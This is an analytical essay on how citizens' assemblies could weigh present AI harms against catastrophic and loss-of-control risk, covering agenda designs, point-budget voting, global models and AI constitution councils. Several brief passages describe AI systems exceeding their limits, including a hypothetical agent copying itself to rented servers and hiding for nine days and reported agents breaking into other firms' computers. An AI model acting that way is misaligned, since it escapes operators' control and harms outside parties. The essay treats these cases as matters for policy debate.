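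Counting future people greatly increases the expected loss from extinction. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of ten million billion (10^16) future people if humanity stays on Earth. A 1 in 1,000,000 chance of extinction then means an expected loss of ten billion lives, more than the number of people now alive, and the jury that gave extinction 11 minutes would have to give it all but a few seconds of its time. The dispute over probability would no longer matter, but only because extinction would take priority at almost any probability. Cremer and Kemp compare this to a story in which a stranger claims to be a wizard and promises the philosopher Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for his wallet. The claim is almost certainly false, but the promised reward is so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

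Jurors can reject that sum and still take extinction seriously. Cremer and Kemp mention the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it would cause, not because billions of people would never be born. Someone who agrees with her would go back to counting the eight billion people now alive and arguing about the probability of extinction. A convenor who appoints a witness for future generations should therefore tell jurors which future people the witness speaks for. Jurors should also know that nobody can check whether the witness represents those people correctly.

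### Where the standards agree

On a question as broad as the future of AI, all four standards support telling participants that experts disagree about whether AI could kill everyone or escape human control. Participants can't choose a topic they don't know about, and future people can't raise it for them. Even a convenor who thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000,000 should give the subject about 11 minutes, enough to explain that the dispute exists. Someone who puts existing victims first has less reason to include it but loses little by doing so, and participants who have heard the opposing case can give better reasons for putting those victims first.

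All of the standards also support letting participants add topics. Organizers may have overlooked a group that AI has already harmed, or a danger that none of their experts studies. A council that asks only about its housing software doesn't have to explain the extinction debate, but there is no harm in recording a juror's worry that nobody could switch the software off.

These standards conflict over what should happen next. For example, 20 jurors with a broad remit might hear both sides of the dispute on the first day and vote 16 to 4 to spend the other three days on jobs. Under Dahl's standard, the convenor should respect the vote, at least if the commissioner left the choice to the jury. The arithmetic for a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction implies that the jurors have given most of their time to the smaller danger. Priority for existing victims supports their choice only to the extent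 that they discuss people who have already lost work, and future generations had no vote.

A convenor who overruled the vote would be doing what Dahl's property owners wanted to do, though for other people's sake instead of her own. If everyone accepted that the chance of extinction was 1 in 10, she might be right to do it. But the number is in dispute, so she would be imposing her own estimate on people who had heard the arguments and disagreed. She has better grounds for letting the vote stand and publishing the reasons of the four who lost.

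## How can one exercise weigh present harms beside catastrophic risk?

Convenors can have the same participants consider both kinds of risk in at least five ways. They can ask participants about their worries before presenting any evidence, pose one question that covers both kinds of risk, describe each kind in equal detail, have separate groups study each kind and then share their conclusions, or ask everyone to divide a fixed budget between the two. A convenor with enough time would combine several of these. No one seems to have fully tested any of them on AI, so most of the evidence comes from exercises that used part of a design for another purpose.

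### Worries before evidence

In this design, each participant privately writes down what worries them about AI before hearing any speaker. The convenor displays the answers in their original wording and the participants group them. A facilitator asks anyone who wrote a short phrase such as "AI taking over" what they expect to happen. The convenor then adds, in a different colour, the dangers that specialists discuss but nobody in the room mentioned. Participants use the combined list to choose speakers. On the last day they go through it again and record whether they dealt with each item, chose not to or ran out of time.

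Organizers tend to omit the last step. The People's Panel and the ai@cam dialogues both collected participants' worries on arrival, but neither seems to have asked the group to account for them at the end.

The specialists' additions are necessary because few people mention catastrophic risk unprompted. If 2% to 7% of the public would do so, a random group of 50 has a 3% to 36% chance of including nobody who would. The convenor can therefore conclude very little if nobody raises it on the first morning.

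The design also favours topics that have been in the news, and letting participants choose speakers favours famous ones. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a 2025 post on a forum popular with safety-minded people, advises researchers to appear on television or popular YouTube channels so that participants will think of requesting them. The author expects some governments, such as France's, to be reluctant to invite such speakers but unwilling to block a participant's request. This is a fair use of the rules, but it helps whichever side has better publicity. A convenor can reduce that advantage by giving participants a list of specialists who disagree, with a paragraph on each one's views.

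### One question for both kinds of risk

The question "Who must be able to halt an AI system, and on what evidence?" is relevant both to people who fear faulty software and to people who fear extinction. Audits, legal liability and incident reporting can also address both concerns, and politicians are already considering some of these measures. After the American elections of November 2026, Wiblin saw signs that large majorities in both parties might support whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reporting and "kill switches" (*A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*).

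But a measure can have the same name in both debates and still cover only one kind of risk. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group, found that industry audit proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss civil rights harms. An auditor who checks whether a model will help someone make a pathogen has no reason to notice that it ranks job applicants by race. The table lists one such gap for each measure.

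| Measure | Use against present harms | Use against catastrophic risk | How a careless version fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Compares decisions about different groups of people | Tests for dangerous abilities | The auditor tests for only one kind of risk |
| Liability | Lets victims recover their losses | Makes companies pay for smaller accidents | Nobody could collect after an extinction |
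| Incident reporting | Shows patterns that no single victim can see | Records near misses | Companies report only expensive incidents |
| Power to halt | Stops a faulty system | Stops a system that exceeds its instructions | The regulator has to wait for proof of damage |

To find such gaps, the convenor can give jurors one test case for each kind of risk and ask for a rule that covers both. For example, a lending tool wrongly rejects 300 people, who lose about £500 each, and an AI agent breaks into another firm's computers during a test but does no damage. If companies had to report only incidents that cost more than £1 million, they would not have to report either case, because the rejections cost about £150,000 in total. The jurors might rewrite the rule to cover any system that exceeds its authorization and any error that affects more than 100 people.

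Jurors who recommend audits would also have to decide what should follow a failed one, or they would settle very little. Miranda Bogen, who directs the Center's work on AI governance, argues that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour without other tools.

The main advantage of a shared question is that people who disagree about the probability of extinction can support the same rule for different reasons. Something similar happened in American politics in 2026, when public anger about data centres merged with fear of AI agents acting against their makers' wishes, as the writer Jasmine Sun describes in a September podcast discussion, ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*.

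The main danger is that jurors neglect measures that help with only one kind of risk in favour of shared ones. A ban on police use of facial recognition would do nothing to stop an AI system escaping its operators, and a treaty against training the most powerful models would do nothing for a tenant wrongly rejected by software. Jurors could easily agree on incident reporting and never discuss either proposal. The convenor should therefore set aside a session for options that fail the two-case test.

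### Scenarios of equal detail

Discussions of present harms usually include names, dates and a victim, while discussions of catastrophe often describe it in a single abstract sentence. A convenor can correct this by writing every scenario to the same length and covering the same points in each: what the system was for, what went wrong, who noticed, who could have stopped it and how sure experts are that it could happen.

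One scenario might describe housing software that learns from past decisions and, for 14 months, marks down applicants with foreign names, until a charity compares cases. The other might describe a research agent that copies itself to rented servers to finish a task and works there for nine days before its operators find it. A specialist focused on ethics and one focused on safety should each edit both scenarios.

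The ICO's juries used part of this design. All four of their scenarios offered the same three systems, but every scenario was about a present harm.

Describing both scenarios in equal detail can also mislead, because it could make them seem equally likely when the housing harm has probably happened many times and the catastrophe may never happen. People also tend to find a detailed story more probable than a vague one, although each added detail makes it less probable. If a route to catastrophe has four steps, each with a 50% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all four happening is about 6%. Convenors can address this by printing estimates for each step from experts who disagree, and by stating how often the present harm has occurred.

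A single story also shows only one route to catastrophe. Jurors who find a flaw in it may conclude that there is no danger at all, so presenting two different routes would be safer.

### Separate groups that trade conclusions

An assembly of 50 people could split at random into two groups of 25. One would spend two days on present harms while the other studied catastrophic risk. Each would write down its conclusions, its reasons and the question it found hardest to answer. The groups would then exchange papers, cross-examine each other and finally write joint recommendations at mixed tables.

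Splitting participants into two groups, one for each topic, doubles the time spent on each risk without lengthening the programme. But each group must then judge a topic it knows only from the other group, and may come to defend its own topic. The final stage could turn into bargaining, in which the groups accept each other's proposals without examining them.

In another version, both groups study both subjects but in opposite orders. This saves no time, but it lets the convenor check whether the order affected the result. O'Flynn and Sood warned that the pairing of topics can also affect results. Suppose participants who began with extinction later give it 30 points out of 100, and the others give it 20. The convenor should publish both figures and note that a gap of that size between groups of 25 could easily be due to chance.

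Participants shouldn't choose which group to join. Most of the small groups in Munich's dialogues picked education, so a group on catastrophic risk might attract only people who already feared it, or nobody.

The ICO juries in Manchester and Coventry are the closest real example, but they never had to explain their votes to each other. Doing so might have shown why they disagreed about recruitment.

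### Dividing a fixed budget

Dividing a budget makes participants say how much more they care about one risk than another. Each person privately divides 100 points, or an imaginary sum of money, among the risks. The convenor displays the totals, people with unusual answers explain their reasons, and everyone divides the points again. City residents have made similar choices with public money since 1989, when Porto Alegre in Brazil began letting its residents decide part of the city's budget.

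An invented example shows how much the method can change the result. Fifty people consider five risks. Each person first votes on all ten possible pairs, so each risk takes part in 200 contests, and then divides 100 points among the risks. The people fall into three groups, each with identical answers. The Priority Score from the OpenAI exercise is based on pairwise votes like these.

| Risk | Points from each of 22 people | Points from each of 18 people | Points from each of 10 people | Contests won, out of 200 | Total points, out of 5,000 |
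|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 35 | 20 | 4 | 154 | 1,170 |
| Privacy loss | 20 | 25 | 2 | 108 | 910 |
| Misinformation | 25 | 15 | 3 | 104 | 850 |
| Discrimination | 15 | 30 | 1 | 94 | 880 |
| Loss of control | 5 | 10 | 90 | 40 | 1,190 |

Loss of control comes last by a long way in the pairwise votes, because 40 of the 50 people put it below everything else, but first in the points, because the other ten give it almost all of theirs. Those ten account for 900 of its 1,190 points. Discrimination also moves ahead of misinformation when points are used instead of votes.

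The pairwise ranking better shows what most people would put first, and the points ranking better shows whether a minority has a fear that the group should hear about. Neither is the true ranking, so a convenor who published only one would mislead ministers about what the 50 people thought.

The lead in points is also fragile. If one of the ten moved ten points from loss of control to job loss, the two risks would tie. If the convenor had allowed no more than 50 points for any one risk, loss of control would have come last again with 790, wherever the ten put their remaining points. Because a cap can change the order, participants should see an example like this one and agree the rules before anyone votes. They should also be able to check the sums themselves, which is a good reason to avoid more sophisticated statistics.

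People can also exaggerate their priorities. If the 18 who care most about discrimination each gave it all 100 of their points, it would take first place with 2,140. Open discussion between rounds discourages this a little, since people have to defend their allocations.

A budget of real money raises another difficulty, because a juror might consider extinction the greatest danger and still assign it little money. A law that lets a regulator halt an AI system costs far less than retraining workers. Convenors should ask jurors to allocate points if they want to know what people fear, and money among priced options if they want to know what people think a government should buy.

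### A 40-hour programme

New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* gives a recent benchmark for how much time an assembly takes. In Snohomish County, Washington State, 40 randomly selected residents met over three weekends to discuss how their county government should use AI. They spent about 25 hours each, or more than 1,000 hours in total. They examined bias, transparency, accuracy, the environmental effects of data centres, and how AI could make county services more efficient, and they approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. These topics suited a county's powers and filled the assembly's time.

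An assembly with a broader remit would need longer. This programme of 40 hours uses all five designs.

| Stage | Hours |
|---|---|
| Participants write and group their worries, then choose speakers | 3 |
| Everyone learns how AI works and where experts disagree | 5 |
| Present harms: scenarios, witnesses, options | 10 |
| Catastrophic risk: scenarios, witnesses, options | 10 |
| Groups that took the two subjects in opposite orders compare conclusions | 4 |
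| Participants test shared measures and divide 100 points | 4 |
| Participants draft, vote, and write minority reports | 4 |

Equal time for the two subjects isn't neutral, since standards of fairness differ on how much time each deserves. The programme is meant to show what would be lost under any other division. Suppose that participants need four hours of evidence and questions on a subject before they can propose anything sensible, and that each option takes two hours to draft, test against the objections of someone who would have to carry it out, and revise. Ten hours on each subject would then produce three options for present harms and three for catastrophic risk.

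If the convenor halves the time for catastrophic risk and gives the rest to present harms, catastrophic risk has five hours. Evidence takes four of them, and the remaining hour is too short to finish an option. Present harms now have 15 hours, enough for five options. Halving the time for catastrophic risk cuts its options from three to none, because participants need the same four hours to learn about the subject however little time remains afterwards. The same would happen to present harms if the convenor took the hours from them instead. Small groups working in parallel could produce more options, but they would still need the four hours of evidence first.

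On the last day, participants would vote on five detailed proposals about present harms and a general call for caution about catastrophic risk. Many would reasonably prefer the detailed proposals. This may partly explain the results of the People's Panel, whose members mostly recommended what they had heard most about. The four hours on shared measures would reduce this effect, because a rule on incident reporting can cover both subjects. But those hours would not produce options needed only for catastrophic risk, such as a limit on training.

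### Which jobs suit an assembly

Convenors also need to decide what to ask an assembly for. Assemblies suit some of the tasks of governing AI much better than others.

Assemblies are well placed to decide what a society values and how much risk it will accept for a benefit. The French Citizens' Convention on Climate did something similar when it turned an emissions target into concrete proposals while considering who should bear the burden. Assemblies are poorly suited to working out why an AI system has just broken into a hospital's network, because that takes specialist knowledge and speed, and the evidence may include details that would help other attackers.

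An emergency falls between these cases. Officials have to act within hours, but people will want to limit their powers. An assembly can set the limits in advance, for example by deciding how long a regulator may shut a system down before a court reviews the order. Afterwards another assembly can judge whether the officials kept to those limits.

Present harms fit this division easily. Participants can decide how many wrongful refusals of benefits are tolerable, and later review whether an agency responded properly to complaints. People whom the software has refused may also help with the diagnosis by describing patterns that engineers have missed. For catastrophic risk, later review is possible only after near misses and limited accidents, because no one would be left to conduct it after an extinction, so setting limits beforehand matters far more.

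One objection is that diagnosis involves values too. When an AI agent enters another company's computers, experts can establish what it did, but the choice to call the event a software bug or a failure of control affects who pays and what regulators do next. An assembly that takes the label from the experts therefore leaves part of the decision to them.

Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, proposes a similar division, in which the public sets values and priorities and experts carry them out. He lists existential risk beside data privacy and economic disruption among the issues that overwhelm policymakers. But he would leave experts to manage issues "beyond public view", such as national security. Governments increasingly treat the most dangerous AI abilities as a matter of national security, so under his division the public could end up setting priorities on privacy and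 jobs while officials alone decided about catastrophic risk. Secrecy alone doesn't justify that outcome, because an assembly can say how much danger is acceptable without seeing secret test results.

### Five models for global deliberation

Davies's 2024 options paper for Connected by Data sets out five models for involving citizens around the world, each of which would treat present harms and catastrophic risk differently.

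In one model, citizens review the results of international AI summits and scientific reports, as the People's Panel did on a small, national scale. The agenda comes from the summit, so a review of Bletchley would have begun with the most advanced models, and a review of the 2026 Geneva dialogue with inequality between countries. Organizers might need to add a separate agenda item on present harms to the first review and one on catastrophic risk to the second.

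A stand-alone global assembly on AI would have room for both present harms and catastrophic risk, but it would cost much more, and no obvious body would be obliged to respond to it. Organizers were already setting up a permanent global assembly, but its first subject was to be climate, according to *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025).

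Davies also describes dialogues that many communities hold separately. These are the best way to hear about local harms, such as a welfare office whose software fails in the local language. Whether they covered catastrophic risk would depend on the common briefing, as it does for the Citizens' Track. The results would also be hard to combine, because 100 meetings about 100 employers don't produce a view about advanced AI.

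The online model uses software to collect and sort the views of very many people. It can record concerns about both present harms and catastrophic risk, but gives participants little chance to examine either. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, an essay series from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, includes a warning that online platforms can engage people without giving them real influence. Its contributors also criticise projects that replace citizens with AI simulations.

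The fifth model adds AI to a deliberation on another subject. The European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience came close to it in autumn 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that about 150 people from all 27 member states met three times and gave the European Commission 23 recommendations. AI was one subject among many, including media literacy, inequality and crisis preparedness. A panel on democracy will naturally think of disinformation when it discusses AI, but the model could work just as well for catastrophic risk if the main subject were pandemics or civil defence. It is cheap because the participants are already there. Its weakness is that they may have only an hour or two to learn what AI is.

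*World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a post written after an international coalition for assemblies on AI launched in February 2025, predicts that most of these assemblies will dilute the subject of safety. It warns that politicians will later cite the results as proof that the public has considered safety, and compares this to a world assembly on climate in the early 1970s deciding that air pollution was urgent and global warming could wait. The post also tells safety-minded readers not to hijack the assemblies, and reports from experience that participants can discuss extinction calmly. The fear is reasonable, but an assembly's result would be much harder to misuse if it listed what the assembly didn't discuss and why.

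### An assembly on the pace of frontier AI

By September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies had publicly agreed that development was moving too fast, but none could slow down alone. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale University, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, wanted a citizens' assembly to help break the deadlock. With Andrew Sorota, they had already argued for random selection in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023).

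Landemore and Tang see two linked races, one among American companies and one between the United States and China. The companies resist regulation at home by saying it would let China win. Both races, they argue, resemble a "stag hunt", in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all hold their positions, but each can leave to catch a hare alone. No hunter prefers the hare, and one settles for it only after losing confidence in the others.

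Suppose that a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each country, racing is worth 4 whatever the rival does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. A country should expect to do better by slowing down if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that its rival will do the same. So the countries need reasons to trust one another more than they need a world government to force them. Landemore and Tang think this requires verification and a witness whom every side believes. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could supply some verification, but a rival government has little reason to trust evaluators whom the companies engage and who apply the companies' own thresholds. For the witness, Landemore and Tang propose an assembly that represents humanity and is independent of companies and governments.

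The argument depends on the payoffs. If racing while the rival slows down is worth 12 instead of 4, because the winner gains a decisive advantage, then racing is better whatever the rival does, even with proof that the rival has slowed down. Some leaders seem to see it this way. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes President Trump telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (Eunews, 2026) reports that Trump dismissed the companies' warnings as exaggerated and that Beijing criticised "fearmongering". It adds that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, would limit any slowdown to the size of the American lead over China. An assembly might change what voters ask of such leaders, but it can't change the payoffs if the leaders are right about them.

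Verifying a pause is also harder than finding someone to witness it. In Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the security firm Gladstone AI, says that the technology to confirm that China has stopped does not yet exist. The researcher Nathan Lambert argues on ChinaTalk that nobody can even measure the frontier, though he still prefers to talk about pacing rather than a pause. If they are right, even an honest assembly could confirm little about whether a pause was being observed.

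Other critics think assemblies receive too much attention overall. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* urges researchers to focus on lasting democratic publics instead of random selection and deliberation. An assembly disbands after its last session, so it cannot press a government to keep its promises. It may also be too slow for a subject that changes every few months. DemocracyNext, which promotes assemblies, argues in *AI governance* that deliberation can slow decisions just enough to make them legitimate and safe. But AI companies would go on training models while the assembly met unless they agreed to wait.

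The public would start from a fairly clear position on the pace of AI. Across five American polls in 2026, Hendrix found that 55% to 77% of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The polls used different wordings, and an assembly could find out what an answer of "too fast" doesn't show, which is how much slower people want development to be and what they would give up for it.

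The question of pace does not fit present harms well. Slower development would give workers and regulators time to adapt, but it would do nothing about the software that landlords and employers already use. The convenor could broaden the question to cover how fast organisations may adopt AI as well as how fast companies may improve it. Participants could also say what governments should do with the time gained, since a year spent only on securing advanced models would not help a tenant facing a biased scoring tool.

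### A global consultation through chatbots

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published a month earlier, Landemore proposed a plan in which present harms fit much better. AI companies would first ask their hundreds of millions of users what they want AI to do for them, what it should never do and who should govern it. This could produce a draft global constitution for AI within months. People would then discuss the draft online, with AI systems as facilitators. Finally, national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the text.

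People could raise job loss, privacy and extinction in answer to such questions, but the evidence on open questions suggests that few would mention extinction, so it might drop out at the first stage unless a later one restored it. Landemore calls "doomism" a terrible organizing principle and thinks people respond to a positive story they have helped to write. An organizer who shared that view would have to take care not to dismiss people's fears as too negative.

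She raises several objections herself. Chatbot users don't represent humanity, the models that summarise their answers have values of their own, and nobody can easily see how a model turned millions of comments into a draft. She proposes having models from several companies debate the draft so that there is a record of their disagreements. That helps, but the same few companies would still control the models, and those companies have an interest in which dangers the text includes.

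### A council to choose AI constitutions

Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, gives citizens a narrower job with a more immediate effect. Frazier proposes a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly chosen Americans, who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. An AI constitution is a document in which a company sets out the values and instructions that should guide its model. The Council would select three constitutions from those submitted by companies, research organisations and the public, and a public entry would need at least 100,000 signatures. Any company that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train its model on one of the three. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, would analyse the candidates and could recall the Council if the technology changed.

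A constitution can address both kinds of risk by telling a model not to treat users differently by race, not to help anyone make a pathogen and not to resist its operators when they shut it down. Some evidence suggests that public input changes how models behave. Landemore reports that Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project drew principles from about 1,000 Americans in 2023 and trained a model on them, and that in some areas its output was less biased than the standard model's. But a constitution cannot prevent every present harm, because a model that follows it can still replace a worker, and a landlord can still misuse its answers.

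Loss of control is difficult to address through a constitution because a model may not follow it. Frazier considers constitutions very effective, but Anthropic's models breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests in 2026, so a good constitution doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Citizens who chose the text might believe they had settled a question that depends on training and testing.

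The procedure also has weaknesses. Companies could choose the least demanding of the three constitutions, which would then become the effective standard. If the Council chose the constitutions by simple majority, 51 members who cared mainly about one kind of risk could decide all three. Letting each member vote for only one constitution would give a large minority a good chance of getting one chosen, though that one might be the least demanding.

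CAISI's role matters most for the agenda, because it would compile the briefing with experts from government and industry and check that no candidate constitution had serious gaps or undue risks. Civil rights groups, people whom AI has harmed, and researchers outside government and industry who study loss of control have no stated part in either task. If CAISI's staff thought mainly about national security, the Council might learn a lot about pathogens and very little about hiring. Frazier admits that the details may contain "fatal flaws". A partial remedy would be to let Council members call their own witnesses during the three months and vote on whether to readmit a constitution that CAISI had criticised.
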